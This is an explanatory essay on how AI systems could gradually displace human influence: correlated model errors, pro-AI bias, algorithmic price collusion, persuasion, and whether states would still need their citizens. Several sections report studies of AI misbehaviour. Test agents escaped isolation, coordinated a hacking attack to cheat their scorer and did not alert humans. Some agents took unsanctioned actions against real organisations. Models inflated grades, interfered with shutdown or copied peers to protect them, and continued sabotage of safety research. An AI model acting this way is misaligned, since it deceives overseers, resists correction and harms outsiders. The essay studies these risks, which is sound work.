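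Suppose AI systems decide 10,000 payments, and each is typically off by $100, as often too high as too low. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out. The total error typically grows only with the square root of the number of payments, so here it is about √10,000 × $100 = $10,000, or $1 per payment.

Now suppose that every system also underpays by $5 each time. Nobody would spot this in a single payment, where the ordinary error is 20 times larger. But the $5 errors never cancel out, so they add 10,000 × $5 = $50,000 to the total error. Over a million decisions, the unrelated errors would come to about $100,000 and the shared bias to $5 million.

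Spreading the work over several models helps if their biases are unrelated. In the middle row of the table, ten models make 1,000 decisions each, and each model has its own $5 bias in a random direction.

| Errors in 10,000 decisions | Typical total error |
|---|---|
| Unrelated errors of about $100 | $10,000 |
| The same, plus ten models' unrelated $5 biases | $19,000 |
| The same, plus one $5 bias that every system shares | $51,000 |

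Separate AI systems could push in the same direction for four reasons. They may be copies of one model. Different developers may have trained their models in similar ways. The systems' owners may all reward the same behaviour, such as raising profits. Or the systems may deliberately coordinate. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, an insurer that buys from a second developer no longer relies on copies of one model, but it still rewards both models for the same behaviour.

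### Copies of one model

Instances of one model often make the same choice when people would make many different ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In another, agents sharing a job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117. Flooding the queue might have worked well for any one agent if the others hadn't done it too. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different instructions and histories.

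AI systems that act alike don't necessarily act together. Anthropic also told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested soon began to sabotage their rivals' work. With the older models, most runs either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Any aim these instances shared wasn't strong enough to prevent the sabotage.

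### Similar mistakes from different developers

Using models from several developers protects less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models, even from different developers. This suggests that today's models may make fewer mistakes than earlier ones but share a larger proportion of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

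Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting and people also converge on them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the amount of excess agreement a researcher finds depends on how she defines independence and which models and questions she includes. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of research on open-ended writing. That research had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. In the reanalysis, some of the similarity remained, but much of it came from answering the same question.

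*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but takes it from earlier research on other questions. Part of the 0.77 may reflect surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

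Shared errors weaken the common practice of having one model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers will both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

both accept = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

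Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and halving each checker's error rate to 10% reduces it to 4.2%.

In the paper's tests of 15 models, one method of reading the models' internal activity gave a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method it was slightly higher. An insurer choosing a second model to check the first would therefore do better to pick the most accurate one than the one least related to the first.

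Adding more checkers also helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models, acting as a panel of judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. But for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and similarly found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong, although there were some such failures in open-ended mathematics and programming. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that a person should review a case, but agreement is much weaker evidence that review is unnecessary.

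Shared judgements can also prevent people rejected by one firm from finding another that will accept them. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%, would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Any sensible employer would presumably have rejected some of these applicants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm everywhere raises the risk of such exclusion. Still, a job-seeker whom one firm misjudges can normally try another, which helps her little if that firm's model makes the same mistake.

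### Whether models lean towards AI

A shared preference for AI could transfer influence to AI systems, whereas a shared mistake about Colombian law wouldn't transfer it to anyone in particular. In *AI–AI bias* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked models to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films. A person had described one option and a language model the other. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several models with downloadable weights consistently tended to choose the option a model had described. Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also co-wrote this study.

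The models may have preferred AI-written descriptions because they were better. But if quality doesn't fully explain the preference, shopkeepers whose customers shop through AI assistants would have a reason to let AI write their advertisements, and people who write their own job applications would be at a disadvantage. Both could happen without models intending to favour other AI systems. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and found no sign that a model preferred its own writing to another model's. Earlier studies of models as judges had found such a preference, so this question isn't settled.

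Models also recommend AI itself. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models for advice on investments, courses, careers and new businesses. AI appeared in most of the recommendation lists and usually came first when it did. That may be good advice at present. But the models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by more than they did for closely matched other jobs, which is harder to defend. Changing only the job title to an AI-related one raised the predicted salary by about 10%. Students who relied on such figures would drift towards AI work even without any deliberate effort to recruit them.

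The earlier example of 10,000 firms asking one model whether to keep their human reviewers remains untested, but *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports closely related experiments. When asked directly, models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When they had to choose whose predictions to rely on, they tended to choose the algorithm, even when they had evidence that the human expert did better. Smaller models were more prone to this. The main experiments date from mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about current models, but they show why asking a model about its preferences is a poor substitute for observing its choices.

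Other tests have found little favouritism, or favouritism that depends on the setting. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models went along more readily with a group that shared their label, even a meaningless one such as "Blue". This effect was strongest when the group consisted of AI systems, but the models did not discount a human group's consensus. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade about 450 transcripts of AI behaviour. Claude gave Claude models higher marks than other models, by about the same margin as the OpenAI and Google models did. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, the remaining favouritism was 0.01 points on a five-point scale.

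### Prices that rise without an agreement

Systems with different designs may still behave alike if their owners want the same thing. Pricing is the best-studied case. The owners of two petrol stations on the same road can both earn more by keeping prices high, provided that each expects the other to match any cut. They can do this without discussing it, which makes it difficult for competition law to address.

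In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs that learn by trial and error could reach prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish and colleagues later found the same with language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their experiments as the first of their kind. Both studies mostly had similar sellers compete. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested what happens when sellers differ, using agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. The "patient" sellers in the table had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

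| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that wants profit now | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simple learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
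| Five patient agents | 3% |

Some differences between sellers therefore protect customers, but pairing a large model with a small one changed almost nothing, because the small one followed the large one's lead. The number of sellers may also matter less than the table suggests. When Anthropic put three to eight agents in a similar game and let them talk privately, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a private channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

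Firms have only recently begun using language models to set prices, so the evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research that found such software was already widespread on Amazon's marketplace a decade ago. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which Keppo and colleagues summarise, found that profit margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms. The experiments with mixed sellers had similar results. The US Justice Department brought a case over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, because it thought that sharing data through the software helped landlords coordinate.

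These results partly support the competition view, because customers were worse off even though the programs had no aim except the profit they were told to pursue. But they also complicate it, because high prices are a sign of weak competition, and firms with comfortable margins can afford to keep people in charge of decisions if their owners want to. The extra profit goes to the owners, which is consistent with the view that they are the real gainers.

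Language models can keep making similar choices even when they would earn more by differing. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which models did this, while people learned to differ. In the paper's own freight market, models at first heavily favored the same few carriers. Whether this lasted depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacity and ratings changed in response to the models' choices. A popular carrier that fills up or raises its price will lose customers even if every model prefers it. No comparable mechanism would correct a shared bias in advice about whether to keep human reviewers.

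### When agents coordinated on purpose

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks. It had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

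Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the permitted method and were looking for a way to cheat. The investigators used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and an agent could have more than one reason.

- 97 wanted information about the program that scored the test, or access to it.
- 66 had a broader interest in gaining access or credentials that the agents could share.
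- 25 were following an assignment from another agent.
- 21 wanted to help other agents or the group as a whole.

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications in detail. If the classifications are roughly right, the agents first came together because they had similar incentives, and then coordinated deliberately. Their search for shared access fits the definition of influence-seeking, but it seems to have been a way to pass the test. Agents sometimes went further and risked failing their own tasks to get information that could help only the others. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of this. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) suggests that the agents may instead have treated the whole group as a larger self.

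The incident is also relevant to Ngo's objection that AI systems would police one another. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. However, these agents shared a goal and had little to lose, whereas Ngo had in mind powerful systems with a great deal to lose. Coordination among the agents also sometimes broke down into conflict.

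Agents can also ignore their limits without coordinating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that some agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during hacking tests. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so an AI office assistant with a spending cap would probably misbehave less often.

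### Whether models protect themselves and one another

A common aim among AI systems would be most worrying if models from different developers sided with other AI systems against their users. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested for this by giving models routine work that would lead to another model's shutdown or deletion. For example, a model might grade another model's work, knowing that a low score would end the other model's use. Nobody told the models to protect each other, but all those tested sometimes did so, by inflating scores, interfering with the shutdown or trying to save a copy of the other model. The rate reached 99% in some conditions and was higher when the other model had a record of cooperating. Models also protected themselves.

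*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated parts of the study with five models and confirmed the general pattern, although the rates for one model differed by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the threatened AI system with a human employee who would lose his job. Across four models, people received about as much protection as AI systems did. The behaviour therefore looks more like reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty to AI, and models could have learned that reluctance from human writing. A supervisor would still have reason to worry, because a model that protects its colleagues gives false reports whether they are people or machines.

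Tests of self-preservation need similar care. In some studies, models with an unfinished task interfered with their shutdown mechanism. They may have been acting to preserve themselves or only to finish the task, and in the second case they would have no reason to resist shutdown once the task was done. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that a model's choice to keep running in the paper's own test doesn't demonstrate a motive.

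Cassel and colleagues studied milder behaviour, such as comforting another model or giving up computing time for it. Across seven settings, a model's treatment of its own model family and of other families differed by up to 13 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured their own families, while Grok 4.3 treated other Grok models worse. Such favouritism would tend to divide AI systems by developer rather than unite them. The researchers also asked models to build experiments that might harm other models if models can be harmed. Some refused or openly added safeguards, but none secretly sabotaged the work.

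AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports a similar result. In 297 scenarios, four Claude models never started sabotaging research on their own, even when the research threatened their continued operation. When AISI placed them partway through an act of sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, two others 3% or 4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. All four could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they might behave differently outside a test.

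The influence-seeking view would have much more support if models from several developers, doing unrelated jobs, repeatedly sacrificed performance at those jobs to increase the influence of AI. Researchers haven't found this. The competition view requires only a shared tendency that nobody intended. The evidence for such tendencies is considerably better, although few of the studies measured their effect on actual firms.

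These tests can miss a small lean, so reassuring results don't rule one out. With 50 runs in each condition, as in the replication, the measured rate can be off by about 14 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%. Detecting a lean of half a percentage point would take about 40,000 runs. A lean that size would change 50,000 out of 10 million decisions.

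## Whether political power depends on being economically useful

Even if AI systems did most of the work and shared the same leanings, citizens could still elect a government to restrain those systems. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would have much effect, because they think states respond to people whose work, taxes and military service they need. Relying on voters to correct the shift in influence therefore assumes that votes would still matter if states no longer needed those contributions.

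### Taxes, soldiers and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who explained many of Europe's political institutions as by-products of war. Kings needed money and men to fight. They could seize some of both, but people hid their grain, rioted or ran away, so bargaining was often easier. Towns and landowners paid more willingly if their representatives could approve the tax, and some of the assemblies that met for this purpose grew into parliaments.

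Mass armies extended the bargain to people with little property. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting millions for the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it could draft men of that age to fight in Vietnam. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to schools. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan educated their people because the economy needed skilled workers, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

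In other cases, people's political power did not match their military or economic usefulness. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when nobody expected them to fight. Tsarist Russia conscripted millions of peasants and gave them almost no say in government. Black Americans served in both world wars, yet southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. Enslaved people on cotton plantations were very useful to their owners but had no political power.

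Being useful therefore gives people political power only if they can withhold what they provide without suffering more than they can bear. A taxpayer who hides her income or a miner who goes on strike can do this, while an enslaved worker who stopped working faced a whipping. But these cases don't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only the weaker claim that people rarely keep power once nobody needs them.

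A rival explanation is that governments make concessions out of fear. Carvalho writes that the industrial revolution brought the threat of socialist revolution, and that all the advanced economies built welfare states to ward it off. On this account, people without jobs could still threaten the government, at least until it had security forces that could contain any revolt.

### What oil money does to democracy

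Rentier states are the closest thing to a real test, because oil revenue lets them manage without many taxpayers. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences between them. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. That fits the theory, since farming employs many people, who receive most of the money before the state can tax it.

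Ross tested three explanations for why oil wealth might hinder democracy and found some support for each. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of it. It can also spend more on its security forces. And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that seem to favour democracy elsewhere. Only the first explanation concerns taxpayers' leverage, and Ross quotes a Middle East specialist, John Waterbury, who doubted it. Waterbury found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but hardly any pressure for democracy.

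Comparing countries can also confuse cause and effect. Ross measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by the size of the economy, and a badly run dictatorship may score high because it produces little else. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed each country over time, with data from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold democracy back.

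Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the two centuries contained little information, since no country produced $100 of oil per person until 1918. Foreign companies then kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments in oil-producing countries nationalised the industry or forced better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies about as often as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil producers.

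The timing supports the theory that revenue matters, because the oil had little political effect until governments got the money. It also limits the comparison with AI, because a state whose AI companies kept nearly all their profits would not become a rentier state in this way. It would be short of money and, if its other taxpayers still had anything to tax, it would still need them.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, these countries scored about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale of democracy, relative to the general trend among them. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP within ten years, while protests for democracy became more common. This is stronger evidence than a comparison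 of oil producers with other countries, because it compares each country with its own past. Some other change around the same time could explain the result, though the researchers think this is unlikely. Even after the change, the oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner also find signs that oil has helped some new democracies to survive. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, defends the fairly narrow claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. This does not show that oil destroys democracies, and whether AI could do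 so is the more relevant question for countries such as France and Japan.

*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) reports a more direct test of the link between taxes and political demands. A large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo sent tax collectors to a random selection of its 356 neighbourhoods. The share of owners paying property tax rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods also became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or send the government an evaluation of its work, an increase of nearly a third. Most residents still paid nothing, so the attempt to tax them seems to have been enough to increase participation. The experiment supports the half of the theory that says people ask more of a government that tries to tax them, but it doesn't show that the government gives them more in return.

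In Qatar, foreigners do the great majority of the work but have few political rights, which again shows that useful people can be powerless, particularly when an employer can send them home. The state could largely do without its citizens' work, yet it gives them free schooling, free healthcare and secure public jobs. Citizens can't vote their rulers out, however, so their position resembles relative disempowerment.

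### Norway had its institutions first

Norway is the usual counterexample. It came sixteenth in Ross's ranking of countries by reliance on oil, just above Iran, yet it has remained one of the world's most secure democracies. It had a constitution from 1814 and votes for all adults from 1913, long before it found its first big oil field in 1969. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) summarises the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl's argument that Norway's existing institutions kept politicians from scrambling for the money. The country was also already rich enough that its government felt little need for new revenue.

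Evidence from one country is weak, but two studies point in the same direction. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares each of 12 countries that had very large oil finds with a weighted mix of similar countries that had none. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but those that were already highly democratic did not.

Bhavnani and colleagues studied about 950 Brazilian municipalities. A national formula based on geography, population and oil prices determines how much offshore oil money each one gets, so a mayor can't get more by being corrupt or well connected. Extra money helped mayors win re-election, especially where local institutions were weak. It weakened voters' control over these mayors, but they still had to win votes, so they used the money to hire more public employees and spend more on their campaigns.

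Norway's experience is good evidence that strong institutions can withstand a large windfall. It is weaker evidence about AI, because oil only slightly reduced the country's need for its people. Most of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms, and a general strike would bring the country to a halt.

No long-established democracy has yet had a government that needs almost nothing from its citizens. Norway's government still depends on its citizens, and Qatar, whose government depends less on its own, is not a democracy. The research on oil therefore can't settle the dispute, though it suggests that countries would be wise to strengthen their courts, auditors and legislatures before the money arrives.

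### Why pensioners have political weight

Retired people do well in politics, even though they earn little from work and few governments could be said to need their labour. Since 2011, British governments have usually raised the state pension each year by whichever was highest of inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, but they froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016. Many of the people who lost out had jobs, and so were more useful to the economy than the pensioners who gained. Older people vote at higher rates, and their votes count as much as those of people who work.

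Pensioners' political influence is a real difficulty for the claim that political power follows usefulness. Within a working democracy, numbers and turnout can matter more than usefulness. But the theory is also about why the democracy keeps working, and there pensioners have the help of workers. Suppose that of every 100 adults, 25 are retired, 60 have jobs and 15 have neither a job nor a pension. If a government cancelled pensions, or cancelled the next election, the 60 workers could stop the trains and withhold taxes. Many of them would want to, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI and robots did all the work, all 100 adults would be in the same position as the retirees, but with no workers to take their side.

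Pensioners' security therefore seems to depend partly on a productive majority, although self-interest can't be the whole explanation. Societies also care for people with severe disabilities who will never be able to repay them, and most voters would be ashamed of a government that didn't. These attitudes could outlast the economic conditions in which they formed, perhaps by generations, but nobody has seen them tested in a society where hardly anyone's work was needed.

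A partial loss of economic usefulness looks much less dangerous than a total one. If electricians and nurses were still hard to replace, they could use their leverage to protect redundant accountants, as workers now do for pensioners. A lot would depend on whether they wanted to, and a government could try to buy them off with high pay and good housing, much as rentier states favour their armies.

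### How much tax revenue comes from work

In the average OECD country, personal income tax and social security contributions each bring in roughly a quarter of tax revenue. About half of revenue or slightly less therefore comes from labour, since some income tax falls on pensions, rent and dividends.

A simplified calculation shows what would happen to that half if the labour share fell. Suppose national income is 100 and the government collects 34, which is close to the OECD average. Workers receive 60, about the American share that Kulveit and colleagues cite, and pay 17 in tax, or 28%. Owners of capital receive 40 and pay 6, or 15%. The remaining 11 comes mostly from taxes on spending. The calculation holds that 11 and both tax rates constant.

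| Labour share of national income | Tax on labour | Tax on capital | Tax on spending and other taxes | Total revenue | Part of revenue that comes from labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 6 | 11 | 34 | 50% |
| 30% | 8.5 | 10.5 | 11 | 30 | 28% |
| 10% | 2.8 | 13.5 | 11 | 27.3 | 10% |

If the labour share halves, labour's part of revenue falls from 50% to 28%. Total revenue falls by only about 12%, because the government still taxes the income that shifts to owners, though at a lower rate. It could make up the difference by raising the rate on capital from 15% to about 21%, or by waiting until the economy had grown by 13%. Most real tax systems charge higher rates on higher pay, so halving everyone's wages would reduce revenue from labour by more than half. Revenue from taxes on spending would also fall if owners saved more of their income than workers had.

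A government can make up for the loss of its workers' taxes with a modest change in tax rates. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this gives it less reason to keep those workers content.

Taxes on spending don't restore much of the government's financial dependence on households. If a household lives on a government payment of $1,000 and pays $150 of it back in sales taxes, the government has spent a net $850 and would be better off financially without the household.

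However, a group's share of tax revenue is a poor guide to its influence. Corporate taxes bring in far less than taxes on labour, yet governments do not ignore companies. Companies also have influence because they can move their investments and lay off voters. Workers who still paid 28% of all taxes would have considerable leverage if they could organise, but much less if each of them was easy to replace.

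### Who can change voters' minds

If people had less work and tax to withhold, they would depend more on their votes for political power. Those votes would protect them less if others could easily change their opinions, and AI systems are now very good at persuasion.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, while the AI systems moved it by about 13.

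The AI systems' advantage came mainly from volume. An AI system typically replied at once with about 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

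In another test, with real money, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to donate. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study and typically spent 14 minutes on a policy conversation, which few voters would do for a campaign.

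Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some voters' chatbots quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an unaltered chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

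The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect on that question could be zero. A more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert version had few chances to work. Four in ten people never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did typically saw about 54 words on the subject in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Timing also exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured the 21 points immediately after the conversation. Given how far the effects faded in the British experiments, much of the 21 points would probably have disappeared within a year.

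Secret persuasion also had a drawback, because people whose chatbot had argued with them found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues suggest that a company that tried it would risk losing customers, and that outside auditors could catch it by comparing the chatbot's answers over time. Still, if a chatbot used by 30% of voters moved 1% of those users to the other side, one side would gain 0.3 points and the other would lose 0.3, enough to decide a very close election.

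### Whose influence it is

In these experiments, whoever wrote the instructions had most of the influence. Velez and colleagues had the same models argue for a basic income with some people and against it with others, and the open conversations moved people in whichever direction the researchers had chosen. A campaign could use such a system much as it uses canvassers, but it could afford many more AI canvassers than human ones, and none would refuse to deliver its message.

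The company that supplies the model could gain influence as well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a contest had equal access to the best AI, its developer could decide which positions it would argue for. Models also differ in how persuasive they are, so a party that could rent only a weaker one would be at a disadvantage. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive.

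An AI system would have influence of its own if it pushed people in a direction that neither its user nor its developer had chosen. The covert experiment gives a faint hint of this. Chatbots instructed to favour a basic income raised it in an average of 3.0 conversations per person, while those instructed to oppose it raised it in only 1.8 and often conceded its benefits first. People's views also shifted somewhat more when the chatbot argued for the policy than when it argued against it.

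Nobody had asked for that imbalance, but the topic could explain it, since a conversation about losing a job leads more naturally to the case for a basic income than to the case against it. In the open conversations, the imbalance ran the other way, with the AI moving supporters of the policy more than opponents. Researchers would have better evidence of a system's own influence if they had models argue both sides of many policies and the same side kept doing better, particularly if that side would give AI systems more to decide.

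## What laws and institutions could slow or reverse the shift

A government that voters elect to restrain AI must be able to take authority back from systems that firms and public offices already use. In June 2026 the US federal government forced a company to withdraw its best models, and in November California barred driverless taxis from its freeways. Both orders took effect quickly, but neither took away something that people would have struggled to do without.

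### A model withdrawn in one evening

On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. The order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Willison (2026), who ran a script to see when Fable 5 would stop answering, lost access at 9:59pm. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day.

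Customers seem to have coped fairly easily, mainly because they had used Fable 5 for only three days. Gartner, a research firm, judged the immediate impact limited in its advice to company executives, *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026). Anthropic's other models still worked, so most tasks could move to one of them. Gartner told companies to choose the substitute themselves, to pause any work that a weaker model might do badly, and to expect that some of it would "fail back" to human staff. It also warned that most contracts with AI suppliers did not provide for a government suspension.

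The withdrawal shows that a government can remove a model with hundreds of millions of users in under five hours if the model runs on its developer's computers. It is less clear whether settled law allows the government to do this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed a report of a way around the model's safeguards, not a formal test. Just Security, discussing a separate executive order on AI, argued that mandatory licensing would need to be authorized by an existing or new law. Anthropic disputed the order that led to the withdrawal but said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

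The withdrawal also gave customers a reason to switch to models they can download and run on their own machines, where neither the developer nor a government can switch them off. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that shares in one Chinese developer of such models rose by more than 30% on the following Monday. These models were already cheaper, with a million tokens of output costing $3.48 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Chinese models had also overtaken American ones on a popular platform before the order. If a government uses this power often, fewer and fewer people may use the models it can withdraw.

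### A permit with one permission removed

California issued a narrower order on November 11, when its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to the permit of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. ABC News reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) that the ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

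Milder remedies had already failed. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May after similar incidents and began restoring them on July 29 (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite the company's corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

Meanwhile, Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, giving more than half a million rides a week. Under the permit, the DMV could take away one permission and leave the rest, whereas the June order had affected every user because Anthropic couldn't separate the foreign ones. Under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, California can act even more narrowly by requiring driverless vehicles to leave and stay out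 of a designated area during an emergency. The state may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars don't comply.

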